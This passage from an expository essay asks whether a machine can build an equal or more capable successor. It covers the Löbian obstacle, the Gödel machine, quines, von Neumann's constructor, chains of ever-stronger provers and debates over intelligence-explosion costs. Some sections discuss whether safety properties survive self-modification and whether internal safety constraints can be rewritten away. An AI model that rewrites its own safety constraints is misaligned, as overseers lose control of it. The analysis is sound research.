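Checking a finished proof usually takes little computation, so for an assistant this is mostly a nuisance. The problem is worse for a designer that has to approve a successor before the successor has found any of the proofs it will act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that work by the same rules as itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

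Suppose a designer takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the designer must first prove in T that building it is safe. The designer can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it must also prove in T that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The designer cannot find all those proofs in advance, so it cannot approve the successor this way.

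The designer could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, if T proved that theory sound. But then each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than the last, much as rank falls in Alexander's theorem. In both cases, the decline follows from the designer's insistence on certainty about its successor.

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to change the rule so that the machine may also act on "T proves A" when it may act on A. A machine might need to establish that a statement holds for every whole number n when it has proved only that T can prove each case separately. Take the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T". T can prove that it proves every case. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check confirms it, and if n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove the general statement, which says that T is consistent. Yudkowsky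 and Herreshoff had asked whether a better theory could close this gap, and Weaver's argument rules that out for every consistent theory of the usual kind.

Weaver's own solution adds a new term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The rules allow a step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, a result that Löb's theorem rules out for "true". Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. People could therefore build a machine that acts on assertible statements and relies on its assistant without acting on false arithmetic. The machine could not prove this itself, so the confidence that the rule is safe would have to come from its builders.

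The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. Another approach drops the requirement of proof. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

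None of this prevents an agent from building its equal. The obstacle comes from a rule about what an agent may approve, and an agent without that rule could copy itself at once. Dropping the rule may be unwise, though. People who study tiling mostly want an AI's safety properties to survive a long series of modifications, and a small risk at each step adds up.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that follows such a rule. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, and its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its goal. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the searcher.

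Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is optimal in the sense that it is better than continuing to search. The machine must prove this while taking into account any better rewrite it might find later, so it won't accept a small gain that prevents a larger one. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

Some useful rewrites have easy proofs. If doubling the speed of a subroutine takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating its exact utility. Schmidhuber also describes a machine that starts with a very long, unrewarded set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever brings a reward. A short proof shows that it should stop setting up and press the lever.

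Löb's theorem makes deeper rewrites harder to justify. Suppose the new program contains a searcher that will make further rewrites based on proofs from the same axioms. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from concluding that these rewrites will be beneficial just because the new searcher will have proved them so. The machine may find another proof for a particular rewrite, but it cannot assume in general that whatever its successor proves is true.

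The machine misses useful rewrites when its axioms are too weak to prove their value or when it has too little time. Schmidhuber dismisses this worry too quickly. He argues that people cannot do much without such a proof either, but people adopt new drugs, aircraft and computer programs based on trials. Wu and colleagues similarly use statistical tests for self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after Schmidhuber's, also tests its changes instead of proving them.

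The Gödel machine could still improve greatly within its limits. As an example of a change to the axioms, Schmidhuber suggests adding theorems that already follow from them, which shortens later proofs without changing what the machine can prove in principle. A machine that made only changes like this, and learned nothing relevant from outside, would never rise in Alexander's ranking, but it could become millions of times faster at finding proofs.

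## Testing the claim against machines that build their equals or betters

Löb's theorem and Alexander's theorem limit what a designer can prove or know about its successor, but they don't stop it from building an equal. Mathematicians have described machines that build their equals, and others that build successors strictly better at something. If the reasoning in a general proof of the impossibility claim would also rule out one of these machines, the proof contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

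### Programs that print themselves

A common argument for the claim is that a designer must contain a complete description of whatever it designs. To design its equal, it would need to contain a description as large as itself, leaving no room for the machinery that reads it. One step is correct. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a finite text cannot contain an exact copy of itself plus anything else.

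But a program doesn't need to contain a copy of itself in order to print one. This is a complete program in the language Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first part stores a piece of text under the name c. The second part fills the gap marked %r in that text with the text itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The output is the program, character for character.

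The stored text is a template for the program, and the program uses it twice, first as the pattern to print and then as the material that fills the gap. The same trick works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A program can print its own complete source code. Programmers call such programs quines and write them for fun in all kinds of languages.

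### Kleene's recursion theorem

The existence of quines follows from the second recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any computable rule that turns every program text into a program text. The theorem is that some program e computes the same thing as f(e). To get a quine, let f turn each text x into a program that prints x. Since f(e) prints e, so does e.

The proof takes three steps:

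1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a new program, and runs that program on whatever input d(u) received. We can write d(u) down without running u.
2. Let v be the program that turns any u into f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). By step 1, e runs v on v's own text, which gives f(d(v)). Since d(v) is e, this is f(e), and e then runs it.

The theorem means that a programmer can include the instruction "get the text of this program" anywhere in a program. The program can then measure its own length, simulate itself for a million steps, or print a modified copy of itself. A designer can therefore have its complete design as data, and any proof that assumes otherwise fails.

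A program can have its own text without understanding it, so Hayek may still have been right that no mind can fully explain its own workings. A sceptic can also fairly object that a quine does very little by itself, because the Python system carries out most of the computation. A better test is a machine that assembles its equal from simple parts.

### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann designed such a machine in the 1940s and also explained why people find the impossibility claim convincing. In lectures in 1949, he observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product as well as rules for building it, so complexity should fall at each step. Yet living things produce others like themselves, and over time their descendants have become more complex. Both views seem obvious,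 but they contradict each other. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) summarises the problem as how a mechanism can produce something at least as complex as itself.

The same intuition had already proved wrong about computation. Turing had described a machine that can imitate any other machine, even one twice its size, by reading a description of it. In a 1948 talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann noted that one would not expect a machine to be able to do this. He wanted a machine that could build any other machine from its description.

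He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. The machine consists of three devices:

- a builder A, which reads the description of any machine and assembles that machine from the parts
- a copier B, which copies any description without interpreting it
- a controller C, which has A build the machine, has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

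If A + B + C is given a description of A + B + C, it builds a second A + B + C and inserts a copy of the description, so the result is identical to the original. The description covers only the three devices and does not have to describe itself, because the copier copies it. As in a quine, the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy.

Sayama points out in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* that the builder must be able to make every part of the copier, the controller and itself. Many builders cannot do this. For example, a 3D printer that works only in plastic cannot make its own motors.

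If the original A + B + C is given a description of A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine, it builds A + B + C + D and inserts a copy of that description. The offspring contains everything its parent contained plus D, and its own offspring will be like it. D could be a calculator, a better sensor or a pair of arms. (In his 1948 talk, von Neumann called the extra machine F.) He also considered a machine that reproduces itself and makes something else as a by-product. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, describes this as the first appearance of the idea of a self-reproducing general-purpose factory.

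The offspring is more complex than its parent when measured by number of parts, but its Kolmogorov complexity is about the same because the parent already contained the description of D. Von Neumann similarly said that a larger and more complex product needs larger instructions. The construction is therefore consistent with the limit on what a closed system can gain.

The construction doesn't explain where the description of D comes from, so A + B + C is more like a factory than a designer. Von Neumann's partial answer was mutation. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually produces a machine that can't reproduce, but a change to the description of D doesn't stop the machine from reproducing, and all later generations inherit it. Selection among the variants could then produce a better D without a designer. A program that designs machines could also write the description of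 D.

Von Neumann died in 1957 without finishing a detailed version of his self-reproducing machine, a pattern on a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation in 1995, using 32 states. The machine's body occupies 6,329 cells and its description another 145,315, and it needs about 63 billion steps to reproduce. William Buckley published versions for the original 29 states in 2008. Most random changes destroy these machines, so they are poorly suited to evolution.

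Much simpler patterns also reproduce by spreading, as a crystal does. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish this from construction. To pass, a random change to the machine's description must reappear in the offspring, a random change to the rest of the machine must not, and the description must not multiply without a machine. It is still a conjecture that some complete implementation of von Neumann's design passes the test.

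### The critical size

Von Neumann concluded that both of his conflicting intuitions were right, but about machines of different sizes. He thought a machine below some critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, while a larger one can build its equals or something more complex, and the process can become "explosive". In 1949 he guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions. By complexity he meant roughly the ability to do difficult and involved things, and he admitted he had no way to measure it.

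The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who took part in the discussion after the 1948 talk, retold the argument in 1952. He agreed that it is natural to expect the second machine to need no more specification than the first, because all our experience with simple machines has been of that kind. Once a machine is complex enough, he wrote, the limitation disappears. He also argued that because the machine can learn, which the constructor cannot, "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment". In this version, the machine uses what it has learned to improve the descriptions. Good made a similar argument more than a decade later, but McCulloch gave no reason to think that the machine would learn enough to make these improvements.

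Von Neumann's design proves the second half of his conclusion, that some machines can build machines with more parts than they have. He did not prove the first half, and in 1948 he said only that it was "probably" true. It depends on what counts as a part and on how much the surroundings do. The Python program above has 41 characters and reproduces its text. A compact grid machine from 2012 has a body of 3,957 cells and a description of 8,920, although a cell isn't the kind of part von Neumann had in mind.

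So nobody can show that an AI is below the critical size just by counting its components. Von Neumann's design requires a way to follow descriptions and a way to copy them. For software, any ordinary computer provides both, since it can run programs and copy files.

### Self-reference and undecidability

Self-reproducing programs also show that "undecidable" doesn't mean "impossible". Sayama describes Fred Cohen's proof that no algorithm can detect every self-replicating program. Like Turing's proof, it uses a program that runs the detector on its own text and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. Yet people often write self-replicating programs, including computer viruses.

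Sayama argues that the connection goes deeper. Suppose a machine tries to find out whether a program halts on its own text by working out the behaviour of that program. If we give the machine its own text, it has to work out its own behaviour, which includes working out its own behaviour, and so on for ever. If we replace "work out the behaviour of" with "build", we get von Neumann's endless line of offspring. Sayama suggests that we can see a living organism as a never-ending attempt to solve the halting problem for itself.

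This analogy is loose, because an organism that reproduces is not answering a question. But Turing's proof and von Neumann's construction are formally similar, since both apply a machine to its own description. The proof derives a contradiction from this and the construction produces a second machine, so self-reference in a task is not evidence that the task is impossible.

### Provers that write stronger provers

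In theorem proving, a machine can produce a successor that is strictly more able than itself. This counters a possible defense of the impossibility claim, that neither copies nor extra parts amount to greater intelligence.

Let T be a sound theory of the kind that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers. A simple program can write down a new theory that has all the axioms of T plus the axiom "T is consistent". Since T is sound, it is consistent, so the new axiom is true and the new theory is also sound. The new theory proves everything that T proves, and it also proves that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

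For example, a program that goes through the theorems of T and stops if it finds a contradiction will never stop. T cannot prove this, but the new theory can.

We can combine this with Kleene's theorem. Let M₀ be a program that contains the axioms of T and does the following:

1. It gets its own text.
2. It prints a new version of itself, with the extra axiom that the theory in its own text is consistent.
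3. It then lists theorems of its own theory for ever.

The new version, M₁, does the same, and so on. If T is sound, each program in the chain proves every theorem that its parent proves and some that its parent doesn't, and the chain never ends. The logician John Myhill usually gets the credit for this kind of result, which dates from his 1964 paper *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*.

This is a much better counterexample than a program that prints a stored chess engine, because each M has the ability in question and builds a successor that has more of it and can do the same in turn. If we rank one sound theory above another when it proves all of the other's theorems and more, there is also a universal improver, so readings (1), (3) and (4) of the claim are false for such provers.

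The gains can also be large. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding an axiom like this one shortens the proofs of some theorems that T could already prove, and that no computable function limits how much shorter the proofs can get. But these may not be theorems anybody wants to prove, and on most ordinary problems a mathematician would probably notice no difference between M₀ and M₁.

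None of this contradicts Alexander's theorem, which is about a designer that knows its successor is truthful. If T proved that the new theory was sound, it would also prove that T is consistent, which it cannot do. So M₀ has its successor's code but no proof that the successor is truthful. M₁ also may not have a higher rank than M₀, since adding a true statement of arithmetic to a theory may leave Alexander's rank unchanged.

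The missing proof does matter if the starting theory contains a false axiom. Let P be a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, and let T be P plus the false axiom "P is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, T is consistent. But T proves that P is inconsistent, and therefore that T, which includes P, is too. Adding "T is consistent" to T produces a contradiction, so the first successor proves every statement, true or false. The method is safe only if the designer starts from true axioms, and the designer cannot prove from those axioms that they are true.

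### Turing's infinite stages

Turing studied this kind of repetition in 1939, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. The original theory is T₀, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the statement "Tₙ is consistent". We can combine the axioms of all these theories into one theory, T_ω, then add the statement "T_ω is consistent" and continue through the ordinals.

At finite stages, there is no choice to make in writing the new axiom. At stage ω, the axiom has to refer to infinitely many earlier theories, so it uses a program that lists them. Many programs list the same theories, and the statement "the theory given by this program is consistent" can be much stronger for one program than for another.

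Turing discovered that for any program P that never stops, there is a version of stage ω + 1 that proves P never stops. We can build this version as follows.

1. Write a program L that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while it also runs P. If P ever stops, L adds "the theory given by L is consistent" to its list of axioms. L can refer to itself in this way because of Kleene's theorem.
2. Since P never stops, L lists exactly the theories it should, and the theory it gives is a correct version of stage ω.
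3. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom "the theory given by L is consistent".
4. Stage ω + 1 can now prove that P never stops. If P stopped, the theory given by L would include a statement of its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The new axiom rules this out.

For any program P, a proof at stage ω + 1 that P runs for ever is reliable only if L lists the right theories, and that depends on whether P runs for ever. If P stops, the theory given by L is inconsistent and proves that P runs for ever anyway. We must therefore already know the answer before we can trust the proof. As with Blum's faster programs, the object we want is easy to write down, but it is hard to know which one it is.

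A mechanical designer can avoid the difficulty by using standard programs for ω, ω·2, ω² and many stages beyond. It will then keep improving for ever, but below a ceiling. If the designer is closed and the chain stays sound, a single program could list every theorem that the designer and all its descendants will ever prove. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, that list leaves out some true statements of arithmetic. For example, the descendants of M₀ together prove no more than stage ω does. This kind of ceiling doesn't limit how much better than people a machine could become at mathematics in practice.

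### Applying these results to AI

A machine can prove more theorems than its designer without being better at planning, conversation or even ordinary mathematics, and a machine with more parts may be no more capable. The constructions therefore don't prove that an AI can design a more intelligent AI. Two papers from 2026 try to address that question more directly, and both mix theorems with proposals.

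Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI equivalent of von Neumann's critical size is "introspection", a system's ability to simulate its own operation. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that gets its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the record of that run and prints a modified version of itself. If the evaluator accepts only proofs of improvement and the modifier searches for them, the program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

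Their main thesis, that a system can sustain self-improvement only if it starts with this structure, is a conjecture, and so is its application to language models. They judge that current models have at most a partial and unreliable form of introspection, and they present this as an assessment of the evidence rather than a consequence of the theorems.

One of their theorems is that such a program can turn into any program. This is false as stated. Under the paper's definitions, each program stores its rules for evaluation and modification, and every step applies those rules, so each program has only one possible line of successors. For example, a program whose rule is to reprint its text unchanged will never become anything else. The proof replaces the stored rules with others along the way, including a rule that just prints the desired program, so it shows only that somebody could choose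 rules that lead to any given result.

The mistake affects a conclusion about safety. Zhang and colleagues argue that no safety constraint inside a program's text is structurally guaranteed to survive, because some line of successors rewrites it. But the constraint survives if the stored rules never change it or themselves. Their advice to enforce safety from outside the program may still be wise, since it can be hard to establish what a complicated system's rules will do.

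They also prove that a finite program with full control over its own text, and no outside source for it, must contain a description of itself and a way to read it. The condition about outside sources excludes many systems. An ordinary program can open the file that contains it, and *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* lists self-examination as a second way for a machine to reproduce, one that early strands of RNA may have used. Zhang and colleagues would say that such a system still depends on outside help. That may be a reasonable definition of autonomy, but depending on a file system doesn't prevent a program from improving.

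Evolution is a harder case for their broader idea, because organisms have become far more capable over billions of years without simulating themselves. Zhang and colleagues place undirected mutation in the degenerative regime below the threshold, but elsewhere they credit mutation and inheritance with producing more sophisticated machines. At most, their conjecture can apply to systems that direct their own changes.

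The other paper, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), starts from incompleteness. It considers a system stuck on a statement x that its axioms neither prove nor refute. If the system's search has reduced x to several simpler statements, and settling all of them would settle x, then the axioms must leave at least one of them open too. The system can add that statement or its negation as an axiom, and either choice gives a consistent successor that settles something its parent could not. With k independent open statements, there are 2ᵏ such successors.

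This is correct, and the paper acknowledges that the system cannot tell in advance which statements are open and which it hasn't settled yet, so some of its successors will be inconsistent. But consistency is a weak standard. By that standard, a theory that adds "T is inconsistent" to a sound T is as legitimate as one that adds "T is consistent". If the statements are about whole numbers, only one of the 2ᵏ successors can be sound. The paper leaves the choice to a selection step and doesn't explain how that step could find the sound successor.

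Its main theorem is that a fixed system that receives nothing from outside cannot produce an endless series of successors that each add information no program could compute from the earlier ones. The proof uses the fact that n generations of a closed system can add only about log n bits. This limit does little to restrict improvement, since M₀ in the chain of provers is a fixed, closed program and its successors become strictly stronger for ever.

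Hegelich and colleagues accept that a short program can produce endless apparent complexity. It can print every possible text in order of length, including the design of every AI that anyone could build. They answer that such a program doesn't select any design. That is fair, since a 1,000-bit design is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of the same length, and an intelligent designer has to find the good designs among them.

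According to the paper, a system must change its language, its rules, its description of itself or the information it receives from outside to escape the limit. Only changing the outside information works. A closed program that rewrites its own language or rules does so by following a fixed procedure, so the theorem still applies to it. The paper also proposes that groups of agents with an unlimited shared memory can do more than any of their members alone. The memory removes the limit on how many states the group can be in, but the group is still a closed system unless its agents observe something outside it. In the paper's argument for groups, the new information comes from the different signals that agents receive from their environment.

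Hegelich and colleagues propose, as a design principle, that AI should be built to extend its own concepts when it gets stuck, but they have not tested this on a working system. Their theorem applies only to closed systems, so it does not limit an AI that keeps learning from the world.

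## Arguing that the design task is too expensive

A sceptic can accept that machines can build their equals and still argue that building something better takes too many resources. If a chain of successors stalls after two steps for lack of computing time, it hardly matters that no theorem rules out a third. But this argument needs figures for the resources required at the start, how fast that requirement grows, and the resources the designer has. Most of the arguments below include only some of these figures.

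### Naam's calculation

The novelist Ramez Naam made the best-known version of the argument in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) recommended both posts and offered a friendly rebuttal. The essayist Gwern quotes the posts at length and rejects their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Naam starts with computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when the field began, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a problem of size N, so a trillion times more computing lets them handle a problem only a million times larger. If a method takes 2ᴺ steps, the same increase in computing adds only about 40 to N.

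Naam then supposes, by analogy, that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, so an AI twice as able as the team that built it would design one only about 70% as able as itself. Naam presumably reasons that the AI can handle twice the difficulty that the team could, which allows a level √2, or about 1.41, times as high. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, which is 2.

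This reasoning wrongly assumes that the team can build only its equal, at level 1, when it has just built an AI at level 2, with a difficulty of 2² = 4. The AI is twice as able as the team, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and reach level √8, or 2.83. Its successor is then 141% as able as the AI, not 70%. Gwern also points out that the AI could make a successor 100% as able just by copying itself.

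Naam's second post has a better model, which a reader, Paul Baumbart, worked out on a spreadsheet. It starts with a designer of ability 1 creating one of ability 2. We can reproduce the main result by assuming that every designer starts from scratch, has the same amount of time, and can handle a difficulty proportional to its ability. If the difficulty of designing a mind of ability x grows as x², ability goes from 1 to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approaches 4. If difficulty grows as eˣ, the limit is about 3.15. Only linear difficulty lets ability keep doubling forever. Naam concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway.

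Every successor in these series is better than its designer, so the model contradicts the impossibility claim. It supports reading (4), that the improvements come to an end, but only if each designer starts from scratch. If a designer instead starts from its own design and does only the additional work, the first step, from 1 to 2, takes 4 − 1 = 3 units, so a designer of ability I can do 3I units of work per generation. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 3.16, 4.41 and 5.72. The gain per generation approaches 1.5, so ability grows without limit, although each doubling takes longer than the last.

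The LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen* describes a threshold that determines whether doublings speed up or slow down when software research runs on a fixed stock of computers. In the simplest model, ability is proportional to Rʳ, where R is all the research done so far, and research proceeds at a rate proportional to ability. Doublings speed up if r is above 1, until returns worsen, and slow down if r is below 1. Naam's square law corresponds to r = 1/2. Finding the true value requires measuring actual research, since it can't be derived from an analogy with molecules.

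Gwern mainly objects to the fixed budget. Naam's curves leave out general improvements in hardware and give each designer the same amount of time. One could equally say that each doubling of ability takes more computing than the last, and then ask how much computing a capable AI could obtain. Gwern adds that the improvement doesn't need to go on forever, because an AI that levels off at four times its makers' ability is still far ahead of them.

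### Getting better at design without getting faster at self-improvement

A commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a 2011 LessWrong post, gives a neater argument for diminishing returns. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, perhaps in expected time, for a designer of ability x to build a system of ability y. Good's argument relies on able designers being good at design, which means that f falls as x rises while y stays the same. An intelligence explosion needs something else, that f(x, x + 1) falls as x rises. The commenter's example shows that the first can hold without the second:

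f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²)

| Designer's ability | Cost of building one level lower | Cost of building an equal | Cost of building one level higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 1 | 148 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 1 | 1,097 |

Here, any given system is easier for a more able designer to build. A system of ability 4 takes a designer of ability 1 about 3.3 million units, a designer of ability 2 about 163,000, and a designer of ability 3 only 1,097. Building something slightly less able than oneself also gets easier as ability grows, but building something one level more able than oneself gets about 7.4 times harder at each level. If the first such step took a year, the fourth would take about 400 years.

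The commenter uses this against Chalmers's remark that raising a person from average intelligence to Alan Turing's level raises their ability to design intelligences from almost nothing to a basic computer. But a basic computer is far less intelligent than Turing was, so the comparison is evidence about f(x, x − 1), which can fall while f(x, x + 1) rises. This objection seems right, and many informal arguments for an explosion have the same gap.

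As a model of self-improvement, though, the function makes progress easier than it first appears, because a designer of ability 3 can reach 4 in small steps. It can build a successor of ability √10, which builds one of ability √11, and so on up to √16, which is 4. Each of the seven steps takes e¹, or 2.72, units of effort, so the total is 19 instead of 1,097. With steps of this kind, going from 1 to 2 takes 8.2 units and going from 2 to 3 takes 13.6. Progress still slows down, but the effort needed for each level rises by a fixed amount instead of multiplying. The commenter needed only one function with the right shape to make a logical point, and did not offer it as a description of AI research.

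### Circuit layout and other NP-hard problems

Some people try to derive how much computation design requires from known results. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" and "quickly" mean that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

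Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods (the conjecture P ≠ NP). A long enough search will always find the solutions, unlike the faster programs in Blum's speed-up theorem, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

A comment under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* applies this to self-improvement. An AI that redesigns its hardware has to lay out circuits, which involves a version of the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a list of cities). An AI that redesigns its software has to manage memory, which involves graph colouring (here, assign a memory slot to each value in a program so that no two values needed at the same time share a slot). Both problems are NP-hard. The commenter argues that if P ≠ NP "in a strong sense", self-improvement could soon run into diminishing returns.

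The comment lists most of the objections to its own argument. The theory ignores constant factors, so a problem can be hard in general and still manageable at every size that matters. Quantum computers may help. Average cases may be easy, and the cases that come up in practice may have regularities that a program can exploit. When another reader objected that hardware and software had already improved very quickly, the commenter replied that the argument was a reason to study the question, not a decisive argument against rapid self-improvement.

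A simpler objection is also available: NP-hardness concerns methods that find the best solution for every input, whereas a designer needs only a layout better than its current one. Engineers have improved chips for decades without solving the layout problem exactly. Comparing two layouts by their length is also easy, so in this case the designer can tell that it has made progress.

### Gwern's replies

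Gwern reconstructs the general argument as a series of premises. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in hard complexity classes, so agents can solve only small cases of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards, and the extra rewards remain small even when added together.

Gwern disputes the first premise by citing results on the travelling salesman problem. People have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Programs that plan by translating a task into logic have also handled cases with more than a million variables and 140 million conditions. These were not the hardest cases, which may well be out of reach.

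Approximation does not always help. For graph colouring in general, even a rough approximation is NP-hard, although compilers colour the graphs that come from ordinary programs well enough. The world tour is also a mixed example for anyone who expects large gains from better designers, because the existing tour is already so good that no successor, however clever, could shorten it by more than 0.0474%.

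Designers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may see worse than a person, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor so it can always determine its position. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

The premise about slightly larger cases does not account for constant factors. A computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs about 10 units longer if the method takes 2ⁿ steps, but about 1,000 units longer if it takes 2^(n/100) steps, which is also exponential.

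Gwern's best replies are about rewards. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. These ratings give Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Chess and Go are hard problems in the theory's sense, but programs still became better at them than any person.

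Gwern also compares brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Cats do not seem ten times as clever as mice, so returns per neuron probably diminish, but people have still remade the planet. This is good evidence that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous effects, but not that the next increase in ability will be feasible. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent, which leaves open how many resources the design task would take.

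### Van Rooij's proof

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) attempt a full proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Their theorem is that this task is intractable even if Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string from a finite set B. For each s, a subset B_s contains the behaviours that people might show. Ingenia can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and must find a program A of at most K bits with

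Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. Ingenia has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d and all large n. For example, if n = 10,000, d = 1 and one of two possible behaviours is right, a program that is right 50.01% of the time is good enough, and Ingenia only has to find one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average.

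The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We get samples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, and we are promised that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that size is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, that margin over chance is below 10⁻³⁰. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are so far apart.

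Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method samples (x, y), as if x were a situation and y a behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

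If a perfect predictor exists, the method will eventually produce something better than chance, and otherwise there is nothing for it to find. This procedure would be fast and almost always right, which would contradict Hirahara's result, so Ingenia has no fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly. They add that building a mind piece by piece cannot help, because if the pieces could be made and joined quickly, then so could the whole mind.

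### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, places the error in the first step. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from any distribution that a fast program can generate, and uses D for both. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on samples from another distribution, and then the procedure fails too.

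The paper's appendix repairs the logic by requiring Ingenia's method to learn from every such distribution. But then the theorem shows only that there are data that look learnable but that no fast method can learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A standard example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

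Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks computers already do. Nothing in it is specific to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and conclude that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones, which takes a few lines of code.

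The formal target is so low that a trivial program might reach it. A random string of bits is almost never something a person would say. People answer many questions with "I don't know", so a program that always prints it does far better than random guessing. Unless the share of situations where the reply fits shrinks very quickly as situations get longer, this program meets the theorem's standard even though nobody would call it human-like.

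A better proof might start from the fact that people with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, including ones whose results are hard to predict. Guerzhoy answers that learning becomes easier if the data include what people write on the paper, and that otherwise the task becomes unnatural, like predicting messages enciphered with a secret key. A proof would also need an exact definition of "human-like", and it would have to allow for learning methods that suit the data, as some neural networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

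Guerzhoy (2026) repeats the criticism in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* and lists the rebuttal as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Guerzhoy is right about the logic of the proof. In a 2026 article that Radboud University announced, van Rooij and Guest continue to warn psychologists against relying on AI.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would not imply the impossibility claim. It would limit how well a machine can learn to imitate people from samples of their behavior. A designer that copies or edits its own code isn't learning from samples, and a successor can be much better than people at mathematics without behaving like them.

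### Why evolution could afford it

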